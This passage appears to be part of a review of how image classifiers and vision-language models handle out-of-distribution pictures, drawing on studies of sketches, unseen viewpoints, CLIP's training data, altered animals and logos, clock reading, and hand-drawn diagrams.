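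A developer who tested a network only on the kind of drawings it was trained on would not notice the problem. The largest network, a copy of Sketch-a-Net's design, scored 91.7% when the researchers trained and tested it on unhurried copies, but 83.3% when they tested it on drawings from live play. The mismatch explains 4.8 points of that 8.4-point fall, since the same design scored 88.1% on live play after training on live play. The other 3.6 points probably arose because the live-play drawings were harder to recognise.

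Time pressure did not make the copied symbols a better substitute for the real ones. Six of the nine classifiers did worse on live play after training on hurried copies than after training on unhurried ones. People also draw in a hurry in Quick, Draw!, and this result suggests that hurried drawings needn't resemble those people make while using a program for some purpose.

Yesilbek and Sezgin then tried to improve the small network without collecting new drawings. They trained it first on 14 classes from Quick, Draw!, and then on the game's symbols with 50 turned or slanted versions of each. For the network trained on unhurried copies, accuracy on live play rose from 85.4% to 90.6%. These figures come from a separate run, so they differ slightly from the table. The gain closed most of the gap with a network trained on live play without these additions, which scored 92.3%.

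The experiment was small, with 768 drawings from live play in nine classes. The researchers used ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside a random tenth of the drawings for testing. If they did not keep each player's drawings together, the network trained on live play was trained and tested on drawings by the same ten people, which would exaggerate its advantage. Collecting the drawings took two person-months of programming and two days of play, which helps to explain why most researchers use existing collections.

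### More pairs of object and viewpoint

Both studies changed what people drew or how they drew it, but not which side of the object the pictures showed. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (Madan, Henry and colleagues, 2020) varied the viewpoint and kept the number of pictures constant. One of its datasets shows each of five car models from five ranges of angle between the front and the side, in realistic computer-generated street scenes, giving 25 pairs of model and viewpoint.

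The researchers removed five pairs from the grid, one for each model and one for each viewpoint, and kept them for testing. A network might never see a Ford Thunderbird from the side, for example, though it would see the Thunderbird from other angles and other cars from the side. They trained each network on 3,400 pictures, but varied how many of the remaining 20 pairs those pictures covered. A network trained on ten pairs saw about 340 pictures of each, and one trained on all 20 saw 170. Both saw the same number of pictures in total, so if the second did better on the unseen pairs, the extra variety must have helped.

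The networks had to name both the car and the viewpoint. Their score was the geometric mean of the two accuracies, so a network with 90% on cars and 40% on viewpoints would score 60%. As the number of car-viewpoint pairs in training rose, the score on unseen pairs rose substantially, while the score on new pictures of familiar pairs fell somewhat. The same pattern appeared with photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable and with handwritten digits in different positions and sizes. However, accuracy on each task alone did not always rise steadily.

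Training on more pairs might have helped only because the network saw angles closer to the ones in the test. To rule this out, Madan and colleagues started with the nearest angles and added increasingly distant ones, and the score on unseen pairs still improved. Networks trained on more pairs were also better at naming the cars from the side to the back, views that no network had seen in training.

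This result qualifies the rule that someone has to collect examples of an absent form. Pictures of a Mitsubishi from the side can help a network recognise a Ford from the side, presumably because the network learns something about how cars look when they turn. This probably works better when the objects are more alike. The five car models have nearly the same parts in the same places, so they look much more alike from the side than a duck and a bus do. The experiment suggests that a collection of drawings without front views of buses might still help a network recognise them if it contained front views of cars and lorries.

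In MIT News' *Can machine-learning models overcome biased datasets?*, Xavier Boix, the senior researcher on the study, warned against assuming that a large amount of raw data is enough. He also described the drop in accuracy on familiar pairs as a tension, since a network that improves on new things becomes less accurate on things it has already seen. A developer who judges progress with test images that resemble the training data could therefore reject the more varied training set, because its results would look slightly worse.

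### Learning the object and the angle separately

Madan and colleagues also changed the network while keeping the pictures the same. One version was a single network that learned to name both the car and the viewpoint, sharing all its layers of filters between the two tasks. The other used a separate network for each task. The shared network did as well or slightly better on pairs of car and viewpoint seen in training, as earlier research had led people to expect, but the separate networks did far better on unseen pairs. They still did better when shrunk to an eighth as many units as an enlarged shared network.

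The researchers traced the difference to individual units in the networks' last layer of filters. To recognise a Thunderbird from an unseen side, a network benefits from units that respond to the Thunderbird much more than to other cars and respond about equally from every angle. They calculated a score for this:

selectivity = (average response to the preferred car − average response to other cars) ÷ (sum of the two averages)

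invariance = 1 − (strongest − weakest average response to the preferred car across viewpoints)

specialisation = √(selectivity × invariance)

Suppose a unit's average response is 0.9 to Thunderbirds and 0.3 to other cars, so its selectivity is 0.5. If its response to Thunderbirds stays between 0.8 and 1.0 at all viewing angles, its invariance is 0.8 and its specialisation is 0.63. If the response drops to 0.5 when the car is seen from one side, its invariance and specialisation both fall to 0.5.

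A unit that ignores the angle can't help name the angle, so the two tasks make conflicting demands on a shared unit. The separate networks had higher specialisation scores, and both the scores and accuracy on unseen pairs of object and angle rose with the number of pairs in training. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not alter the units directly to see whether accuracy changed. An ordinary classifier only names objects, so it already resembles the separate networks. The finding matters more to developers who plan to teach a classifier about angles by training it to predict them too.

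### CLIP and the source of its robustness

Madan and colleagues controlled every picture, which is possible with a few thousand images but not with the collections used to train today's largest networks. Those collections come from the web, where many pictures already have captions. OpenAI trained CLIP, released in 2021, on 400 million pairs of images and captions.

CLIP has two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. In training, the program takes a batch of captioned pictures and compares every picture's list with every caption's. It then adjusts both networks to make matching lists more similar and all the others less similar, using what researchers call a contrastive loss. A batch of 1,000 pairs provides 1,000 right matches and 999,000 wrong ones. To classify a photograph, the user writes a sentence for each class,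 such as "a photo of a shoe", and the program picks the sentence whose list is most similar to the photograph's.

Researchers call a classifier robust if its accuracy falls little under a distribution shift. On ImageNetV2, a second set of photographs that researchers collected to imitate ImageNet's own test, most networks trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points. CLIP lost six. To find out why, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, used a measure called effective robustness:

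effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy that its ImageNet score would predict

Effective robustness is a network's accuracy on a shifted test, such as sketches, minus the accuracy predicted from its ImageNet score. The prediction comes from a line fitted to many networks trained on ImageNet. In an invented example, if networks with 70% accuracy on ImageNet typically get 25% on sketches, a new network that gets 70% on ImageNet and 45% on sketches has an effective robustness of 20 points. The subtraction matters because networks that are better overall also tend to do better on shifted tests.

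Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes.

- **The number of pictures.** Earlier studies had trained networks on random fractions of a dataset. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness did not change.
- **Captions in training.** The researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one network on the captions and another on ordinary class labels for the same photographs. The network with captions was no more robust.
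- **Sentences in testing.** In more than a hundred experiments, they varied the sentences and class names that CLIP compares with a picture. Some choices changed its accuracy a great deal, but none made it more robust in a way that merely lowering its accuracy would not.
- **The contrastive loss.** Networks that learned from ImageNet with several contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness.
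- **The training distribution.** Changing the source of the pictures made a large difference.

The evidence for the last cause came from models trained on about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures. CLIP's method reached 37.9% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted tests. The researchers then trained a network on the pictures alone and taught it class names from the 11% of pictures whose captions contained the name of exactly one class. This network had no text component, but it scored 35.7% and 18.8%, and its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's. Fang and colleagues conclude that captions help indirectly, by letting people assemble a varied collection without labelling it.

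*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the source of CLIP's robustness an open question. Fang and colleagues had worked with much weaker models than OpenAI's, could not inspect OpenAI's unreleased training pictures, and did not identify which property of the pictures matters. The web contains more kinds of photograph than ImageNet, and that variety might teach a network to recognise objects in any style. But CLIP might also recognise drawings simply because it had seen many of them, a doubt Hendrycks and colleagues also raised about training on Instagram pictures.

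### Removing drawings from web data

An earlier attempt to separate these explanations removed web pictures that closely resembled those in the tests, and CLIP still did well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures, more than 11 million, were renditions. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tried to remove all renditions, whether or not they resembled a test picture (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024).

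The team started with about 200 million captioned web pictures. One researcher sorted 19,000 of them by hand into photographs, renditions and ambiguous cases, mainly by whether the picture kept the fine texture of real surfaces. The team then trained programs to sort the whole collection, with thresholds strict enough that about 98% of the pictures selected for each group should belong there. This left 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. At the same thresholds, the programs classified 7.9% of the web pictures as renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training pictures.

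The researchers then trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million pictures. They cleaned the test sets, because several of the rendition sets contained photographs. They then tested the resulting models on five sets of photographs, including ObjectNet, and on seven sets of renditions, including ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and drawings from Quick, Draw!.

| Training pictures (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
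|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half and slightly raised accuracy on photographs. The 17.8% figure averages results on sketches, paintings, clip art and other styles. On most rendition tests, CLIP trained on photographs was about 40% as accurate as CLIP trained on random web pictures. The ratio was about the same with 4 million training pictures as with 57 million, so adding photographs did not close the gap.

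This is strong evidence that CLIP recognises drawings largely because its training data include them. It doesn't prove that models learn nothing about drawings from photographs, since 17.8% is far better than guessing among hundreds of classes. When the researchers added renditions to fixed sets of photographs, models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. Models seem to learn features from photographs that are useful for drawings, and then learn to use those features from a smaller number of drawings. Lamb and colleagues' experiment with labelled photographs and unlabelled sketches fits this account.

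Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point and raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points. The loss on photographs was much smaller than the one Madan and colleagues saw on familiar pairs, perhaps because the remaining 44 million photographs were still plenty for learning to recognise photographs.

Drawings in the training data, however, did not help CLIP recognise objects at unusual angles, such as a chair lying on its side. On the harder sets of photographs, including ObjectNet, CLIP trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as CLIP trained on the full range of web pictures. But nobody removed photographs of objects at unusual angles from the training data, so CLIP may have recognised such chairs because it had seen some. Testing this would require a program to find and delete those photographs.

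The researchers did not control which objects appear in each set, so removing renditions may also have removed most pictures of some things, such as dragons. They also tested a small version of CLIP, although they argue that larger models would show the same gap because the ratio stayed steady. The dispute over captions also continues, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xue and colleagues that found some benefit from detailed captions.

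### Learning from several views of one scene

Web collections contain many pictures of chairs but seldom several pictures of the same chair from known positions. A network trained on them gets varied viewpoints but no direct information about how one view relates to another. Since 2024, researchers have developed networks that train on sets of pictures of a single scene. The best known is VGGT, from 2025. It receives several pictures from different positions and learns to predict where each camera stood, how far away each visible point is and which points in different pictures match. It also learns to estimate how reliable its predictions are. Its design includes no rules of geometry.

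Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, compared VGGT with more than 300 people on a test of shape perception. Each trial has three pictures, two of the same object from different angles and one of a different object, and the task is to pick the odd one out. Some objects are familiar, such as chairs and lamps, and others are invented shapes.

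VGGT received no training on this task. The researchers gave it the pictures two at a time and read out its confidence in its distance estimates. Confidence should be higher for two views of one object, because they fit together, than for pictures of different objects. The program chose the picture that produced the least confidence when paired with the others.

A score of 0% is what guessing would give, and 100% is a perfect result. VGGT scored 83.0% and people 78.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. DINOv2, the network VGGT uses for its first stage of processing, scored 28.5% when the researchers compared its descriptions of the three pictures. Because guessing among three pictures is right a third of the time, these scores correspond to about 89%, 86% and 52% correct answers. Earlier models had matched people only on objects like those they had trained on.

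The same trials were also hard for both VGGT and people. People were right on 63.0% of the trials where VGGT was least confident and 92.5% of those where it was most confident. They took about a second longer on trials that VGGT solved only in its later layers than on those it solved early. The researchers note that VGGT processes the pictures in one pass, while people move their eyes back and forth between them, so the match may only mean that hard trials are hard for any method.

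Judging shape is a different task from naming an object. The odd-one-out test always includes a second view of the object and doesn't require knowing what it is, whereas a classifier has to connect a single picture with a word. Someone can tell that two photographs show the same unfamiliar machine part without knowing its name, and can recognise a violin from its f-holes without working out its shape. DINOv2, for example, scored 66.4% on ObjectNet with a final layer trained to name things, but only 28.5% on the odd-one-out test. Bonnen and colleagues did not test whether VGGT can name objects from odd angles. They also used objects in colour or greyscale with visible surfaces, so their result doesn't show that VGGT could work out the shape of an object from a line drawing.

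Training on several views might still help with naming. If a network represents the front and side of the same bus similarly, labelling the side view might be enough for it to name the front view too. This would give the network information about the unseen side of an object, which altered copies of a sketch cannot show. To test this, a network would have to learn names from one set of views and apply them to another.

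### How much the network's design matters

VGGT differs from DINOv2 in design as well as in training data. It can compare pictures with each other while it processes them, so the 54-point gap between the two networks can't be credited to the data alone. Three other networks trained on several views of scenes scored lower than people, so this kind of training isn't enough by itself to match human scores.

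Experiments that kept the pictures the same and changed the classifier give clearer evidence that design matters. In Yesilbek and Sezgin's study, the support vector machine scored 98.7% on live play after training on the few hundred drawings from the game. The best of the seven neural networks scored 92.3% with the same drawings, and adding altered copies and extra training on Quick, Draw! raised the best score only to 95.1%. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned 17 networks pretrained on ImageNet, and their accuracy on TU-Berlin ranged from 58.6% to 79.7%. Both studies tested the classifiers on drawings similar to those used in training, so they show that design affects recognition in general, but not that it helps with unusual pictures.

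Besides the advantage of separate networks, Madan and colleagues found that a design step called pooling was critical for recognising handwritten digits in unfamiliar positions. Pooling combines a filter's outputs from across the whole picture, so the result depends less on where a pattern occurs. When they removed pooling without changing the training data, the network's ability to name digits in new positions fell to the baseline level.

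Sabour (2025), in the thesis *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction*, argues for going further, with networks that divide a picture into objects without human labels. Sabour expects these networks to cope better with unfamiliar kinds of picture and to avoid some of the biases people introduce when building datasets. Such a network might also help with clutter, since it could separate a shoe from the scribble beside it and ignore the scribble. But Sabour tests the methods on finding the parts of moving objects and on reconstructing scenes, not on naming drawings.

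Fang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since CLIP's robustness hardly depended on how the network learned. Both findings can be true if a network's design supplies only what is true of all objects. A digit remains the same digit when it moves, so a network can have that rule built in. Madan and colleagues also tried networks with built-in rules for rotation, and these too did better on unseen pairs after training on more pairs. No rule of geometry connects a pizza slice with a whole pie, or a British socket with a Canadian one, so a network has to learn from examples that they share a name.

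## Since 2025: Vision-language models and pictures that break convention

A classifier that picks from a fixed list may label a five-legged dog "dog", but it cannot indicate the fifth leg. A vision-language model answers in text, so a user can ask it how many legs the dog has. CLIP, by contrast, can only choose among sentences the user supplies.

Most vision-language models join a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder, which is similar to the image half of CLIP, turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a step called projection converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then writes the answer piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the question, the picture and the answer so far.

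A vision-language model can acquire a bias towards the usual form of things from text as well as from pictures. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers either train the language model on text alone and attach the vision encoder later, or train it on text and pictures together from the start. In both cases it can learn from text that chickens have two legs and that the flag of the United States has 50 stars. More varied pictures might therefore not be enough to correct the bias.

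### Animals with an extra leg

Vo and colleagues tested this by changing one detail in otherwise typical pictures of familiar things. They generated side views of well-known animals and had an image generator add one leg to each. After checking the results by hand, they kept 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They also added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, removed stars from flags and took single pieces off chessboards. They asked neutral questions that did not name the animal, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

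Five leading models of early 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures they were right 17.05% of the time on average, and 75.70% of their answers gave the usual number or the well-known answer. GPT-5, released in August 2025 and tested later, scored 30.72%.

| What the researchers altered | Accuracy of the five models | Accuracy of GPT-5 |
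|---|---|---|
| Animals: one extra leg | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Car and shoe logos | 6.1% | 15.0% |
| Flags: one star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3% | 25.8% |
| Chess and Chinese chess: one piece missing or replaced | 26.3% | 84.7% |
| Game boards: one row or column more or fewer | 2.3% | 18.2% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.9% | 48.5% |
| Grids of dots or strokes with one odd cell | 22.4% | 18.2% |

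The illusions raise the averages because their questions are yes-or-no, so guessing is right half the time. Without the illusions, the five models average 11.4%. GPT-5 had largely overcome the problem for chess pieces, but hardly at all for animals.

The researchers invented the patterns in the grids, so no model could have memorised them. Even so, more than half of the wrong answers gave the number that the surrounding cells suggested. Apparently, a regular pattern within a single picture can mislead a model much as a learned fact can.

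Asking yes-or-no questions instead of asking for a count didn't help either. When the researchers asked questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models' accuracy on altered pictures was 25.11%. When shown each altered animal next to its original and asked whether the two had the same number of legs, the models correctly answered "no" only 11.76% of the time, although guessing would give 50%.

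### Removing the background and asking for a second look

Removing the background raised the five models' average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and cut the share of answers that gave the usual number from 75.70% to 35.12%. Other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%, so the models often stopped giving the usual number without finding the right one.

The change also removed more than scenery. In a related experiment, the cropped pictures of animals kept only the lower half, with the legs, so a model had less information for identifying the animal. Cropping enlarges the object too, as it did in Borji's test of ObjectNet photographs, but that probably explains little here, because tripling the width of the whole picture from 384 to 1,152 pixels raised accuracy by only about three points.

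Asking the models to check their work had little effect. A follow-up request to double-check the answer raised accuracy by 2.70 points, to 19.75%. Telling them to ignore prior knowledge and rely only on the picture raised it by 1.87 points. Printing the subject's name above the picture, such as "Adidas", lowered accuracy by 4.49 points. Putting names into the questions also lowered it, for example from 44.1% to 15.6% for o4-mini on chess pieces. The names give no visual evidence against the correct count, so they probably do harm by strengthening an association learned from text.

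### Later tests of altered pictures

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (July 2026) covers a wider range of pictures and compares accuracy on original pictures with accuracy on edited ones that contradict expectations.

| Type of question | GPT-5, original | GPT-5, altered | Claude Sonnet 4, original | Claude Sonnet 4, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether something is present | 97.1% | 57.7% | 88.8% | 62.3% |
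| Counting | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.1% | 19.5% |
| Fashion | 67.8% | 44.3% | 55.5% | 42.6% |
| Industry | 72.6% | 85.1% | 77.7% | 67.3% |
| Medicine | 60.8% | 31.5% | 47.6% | 41.5% |

Performance fell most on counting questions, and in nearly all of its counting errors on altered pictures, GPT-5 gave the number one would normally expect. But GPT-5 did better on altered industrial pictures than on the originals, so an unexpected detail doesn't always make a question harder. The medical questions were difficult even with the original pictures, so the losses there are harder to interpret.

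Both models date from 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. These scores don't show whether the newer models still have the weakness.

### Not seeing the leg, or seeing it and answering "four"

When a vision-language model answers "four" for a five-legged dog, it may have failed to detect the fifth leg, or its vision encoder may have registered the leg and its language model may have defaulted to the usual number. Bayes' rule shows why we can't tell which happened from the answer alone. Suppose one dog picture in 10,000 shows five legs, and the visual evidence is 100 times as likely if the dog has five legs as if it has four. The odds still favour four by about 100 to 1. A model with poor vision and a reasonable expectation would therefore give the same wrong answer as a model with good vision and an extremely strong expectation.

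*CounterCount* (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on altered pictures and sorted their answers into three groups: the number shown, the usual number, and any other number. If a model were simply bad at counting, its errors would be spread over several numbers. Errors concentrated on the usual number show that expectation influenced the answers, but not whether the model made out the altered detail.

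Vo and colleagues used linear probes to examine a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision-S. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the numbers inside a network, which stays unchanged. If the probe can tell four legs from five, those numbers contain that information. The researchers trained the probes on 5,598 pictures of mammals and tested them on 696 others.

| Where the answer came from | Four or five legs | Four or five rectangles |
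|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Probe after projection | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 100.0% |
| The complete model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The information about the fifth leg survived almost to the end, but the model still answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the vision encoder detects. The rectangle results complicate this conclusion, because the model was right only 65.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, even though there is no usual number of rectangles to bias its answers. Some of its errors therefore come from difficulty turning what it has encoded into a number. The probes were also trained on thousands of labelled examples of this one distinction, and may have used traces that the image generator left when it added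 a leg.

Attention maps, which show which parts of a picture a model weighs most heavily when answering, gave similar evidence. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted the rings in an altered Audi logo, it gave strong weight to all five but answered "4". This is one of several selected examples, and a model can weigh a ring heavily without counting it.

Another test weakened the expectation to see whether the models would then answer correctly. The researchers showed GPT-4.1 and o4-mini a four-legged and a five-legged animal with verified labels, then added a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Accuracy on animals rose from 9.5% to 60.8% for GPT-4.1, but only from 0.2% to 8.3% for o4-mini. The usual number fell from 97% of o4-mini's answers to 13%, but about 79% of its answers were now neither the usual number nor the right one, so habit can't be the only obstacle for that model.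 The result for GPT-4.1 is less clear than it looks, because 68 of the 91 animals had five legs, and always answering "five" after the hint would have scored 75%.

Models trained to point at things before counting them did much better on animals. Moondream-2B, a very small model that marks the position of each item and counts the marks, answered correctly for 74.4% of the altered animals. Molmo-72B reached 90.1% on the animals where it used pointing, compared with 48.9% overall, although it chose when to point and may have done so on easier questions. The pictures clearly contained enough information, and basing the answer on individual legs makes a model less likely to answer from habit. But Moondream-2B scored only 1.8% on game boards and 0% on the grids.

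People also give the usual number when they see too little. Vo and colleagues had 78 people read the question, look briefly at a picture of an animal and choose an answer from a list.

| Time to look | Right on altered animals | Gave the usual number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| 0.5 seconds | 70.0% | 17.5% |
| 1 second | 82.9% | 14.3% |
| 2 seconds | 93.8% | 5.0% |

Even the people who saw the pictures for only a fifth of a second did far better than the five models, which averaged 2.1%. The pattern fits the calculation above, in which expectation determines the answer when the impression is vague, and more evidence overcomes that expectation. The same people would probably have had no difficulty with the altered pictures if they had looked for longer.

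More knowledge may strengthen the expectation. In two pairs of open models, the larger model gave the usual number more often. The larger Qwen2.5-VL model gave it 67.9% of the time and the smaller one 52.6%, while the larger Pixtral model gave it 72.3% of the time and the smaller one 59.0%. Two pairs are too few to establish a rule, and GPT-5, a far more capable model, gave the usual answer less often than the five earlier models.

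### Clock faces

Clocks provide a similar test without any image editing. Advertisers usually set watches to about ten past ten, which makes that time over-represented in product photographs, whereas a working clock shows every time equally often. IPTC (2026), a research centre at the Technical University of Madrid, notes that reading a clock takes several steps. The reader has to find the hands, judge their directions and convert these into a time.

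*Lost in Time* (February 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 62 clocks with six kinds of face. In September, Alek Safar's larger test, ClockBench, gave 180 clock faces to 11 models and five people (Illingworth, 2026, *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*). People read 89.1% of them correctly, and the best model read 13.3%. When they misread a clock, people were typically off by three minutes and the best model by an hour.

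The best scores have risen quickly since then.

| When | Best model listed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% |
| Later leaderboard, with models up to Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen 3-VL 235B Instruct | 39.4% |
| Spring 2026 | Best model at the time | 50.1% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 66.7% |
| People, on the later version | | 90.7% |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, the second from ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* and the third from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). On the later leaderboard, GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, Gemini 3 Pro 28.9% and Claude Opus 4.1 8.3%, all models from 2025. The rows are not exactly comparable, because Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 13.3% to 18.9% between the first two versions. But that rise is far too small to explain the difference between 13.3% and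 66.7%.

Illingworth attributes the progress to the benchmark. Reading a clock has a right answer, and anyone can generate as many labelled examples as they like, so developers had a target and the data to reach it. This explanation is plausible, but there is no evidence from the developers about what they changed.

The link between these errors and ten past ten is also mostly an inference. Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, think that models probably fail because their training sets contain few pictures of clocks at different times. They tested whether fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) could fix this in GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning helped, but tests with different clocks showed limits in how well the models generalised. This would be expected if training had covered too few kinds of clock, whichever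 times or designs were missing.

The best model in 2025 was typically off by one hour, which suggests that it took some information from the hands rather than always answering "ten past ten". If the times on the clocks are spread evenly, someone who always gave that answer would typically be off by about three hours, counting the shorter way round the dial. To measure the convention's effect directly, researchers would have to count how many wrong answers fall close to 10:10.

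Some errors in reading clocks come from the length of the hands rather than from habit. The blog post *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* reports that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the numerals, but that accuracy falls sharply when the tip stops short. The model then has to extend the line in its representation of the picture, and it does this badly. The hour hand is shorter, which would explain why models misread it more often than the minute hand. Misreading it could also produce the typical one-hour error.

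Longer reasoning didn't help in 2025, which also suggests that the models had trouble seeing the pictures correctly. On the later leaderboard, Qwen 3-VL Instruct scored 39.4%, while Qwen 3-VL Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, scored 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 11.1%. If the models had seen the hands correctly but answered too hastily, more reasoning should have helped. The versions may differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

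*It's About Time* (2021) had already described a program built to read clocks, which crops the picture to the clock and converts it to a standard view before reading the hands. In the published examples, it handles unusual designs, low resolution and clocks seen from an angle, though in one failure it swapped the two hands. As with the models that point before they count, a separate step for processing the picture seems to help.

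### Hand-drawn sketches

By 2024, the strongest vision-language model could handle unusual angles alone: Gemini 1.5 Flash matched people on Ollikka and colleagues' images of objects in odd poses. Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2025) report in *O3SLM* that sketches were still a problem in late 2025. They attribute this to the lack of a large dataset combining sketches, photographs and written instructions, and they built one to train their own model. Their explanation fits the experiments on CLIP, which recognised drawings largely because it had been trained on them.

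Models may already handle hand-drawn technical drawings as well as neat ones. *Perception Before Simulation* (November 2026) tests whether models can turn a sketch of a mechanical system into working simulation code. With Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, the main method succeeded on seven of eight computer-generated sketches, and on eight, six and seven of the eight in three hand-drawn sets. The sample is small, and engineering sketches generally use standard symbols, so even hand-drawn ones follow a convention. On a larger set of 115 sketches, the method succeeded 76.5% of the time when the model first identified the elements present, and 37.4% without that step.

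Checking a drawing for mistakes is harder, because the model has to notice where the drawing differs from what it should show. *SketchJudge* (2026) tests how well models grade hand-drawn physics and geometry diagrams, charts and flowcharts. Without a reference answer, the commercial model Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision reached an accuracy of 64.0%, ranging from 57.1% on physics to 73.9% on charts.

Some drawing conventions seem to be stored in the language model. In *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs* (October 2026), Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues showed nine models finished sketches with a shuffled list of the parts, and asked for the order in which a person had drawn them. A coffee cup's body usually comes before its handle, for example. The researchers scored each answer by the longest sequence of parts that it shared with the most common human order. A model that swapped two neighbouring parts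 out of four would score 0.75.

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.89, and GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both scored 0.85. All three date from 2025 and are the smallest models in their families. A random order of three parts averages 0.67, so these scores are less impressive than they look. The variation between classes is more informative. Over 90% of people drew the parts of aeroplanes and suitcases in the same order, but fewer than 40% did so for pigs and houses. The models also matched the common order more closely where people agreed more with one another, with an average correlation of 0.58.

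A finished sketch gives little evidence of which line was drawn first, so a model has to answer mostly from expectations about drawing order. Utintu and colleagues tested this by replacing the sketch with a blank, leaving it out or supplying the wrong one, and concluded that the language model has learned the conventional order. They used only sketches whose parts people had drawn in the most common order, so the test shows that the models have learned that order, but not how they would handle a drawing that departs from it.

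A September 2026 contest between models came closer to that question. Huxiu's *1350张图后 GPT-6 Astra险胜* ("After 1,350 drawings, GPT-6 Astra narrowly wins", 2026) describes how eight competing models and one reference model each drew 150 words or phrases and guessed one another's drawings. GPT-6 Astra scored 75.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash 74.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 74.3, differences that could be due to chance. Models scored between 70 and 87 on ordinary words, but at most 34 on phrases that defy common sense. Most guesses for a mouse chasing a cat were wrong, and no model guessed a cat cleaning up after a person. When a drawing was slightly unclear, models tended to guess the usual situation instead.

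Convention affected the models' drawings as well as their guesses. All the models drew soldiers in camouflage for a Chinese slang term that literally means "special-forces tourism" but refers to packing many sights into a short trip. A low score on these phrases can therefore mean that the model drew the usual thing, that another model guessed the usual thing, or both. The models' drawings may also be easier for other models to recognise than people's drawings are, so the scores for ordinary words may overstate how well models recognise human sketches.

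More detail hardly changed how often the models guessed correctly, with accuracy differing by only 4.4 percentage points between the drawings with the most elements and those with the fewest. But when DeepSeek used 222 elements to draw a Chinese idiom about a thief who covers his own ears while stealing a bell, all seven competing models guessed wrong. Gemini drew the same idiom simply, and all seven of its competitors guessed right. The extra elements were meant to be part of the scene, so they are a different kind of difficulty from a stray line or a name scribbled beside a shoe.
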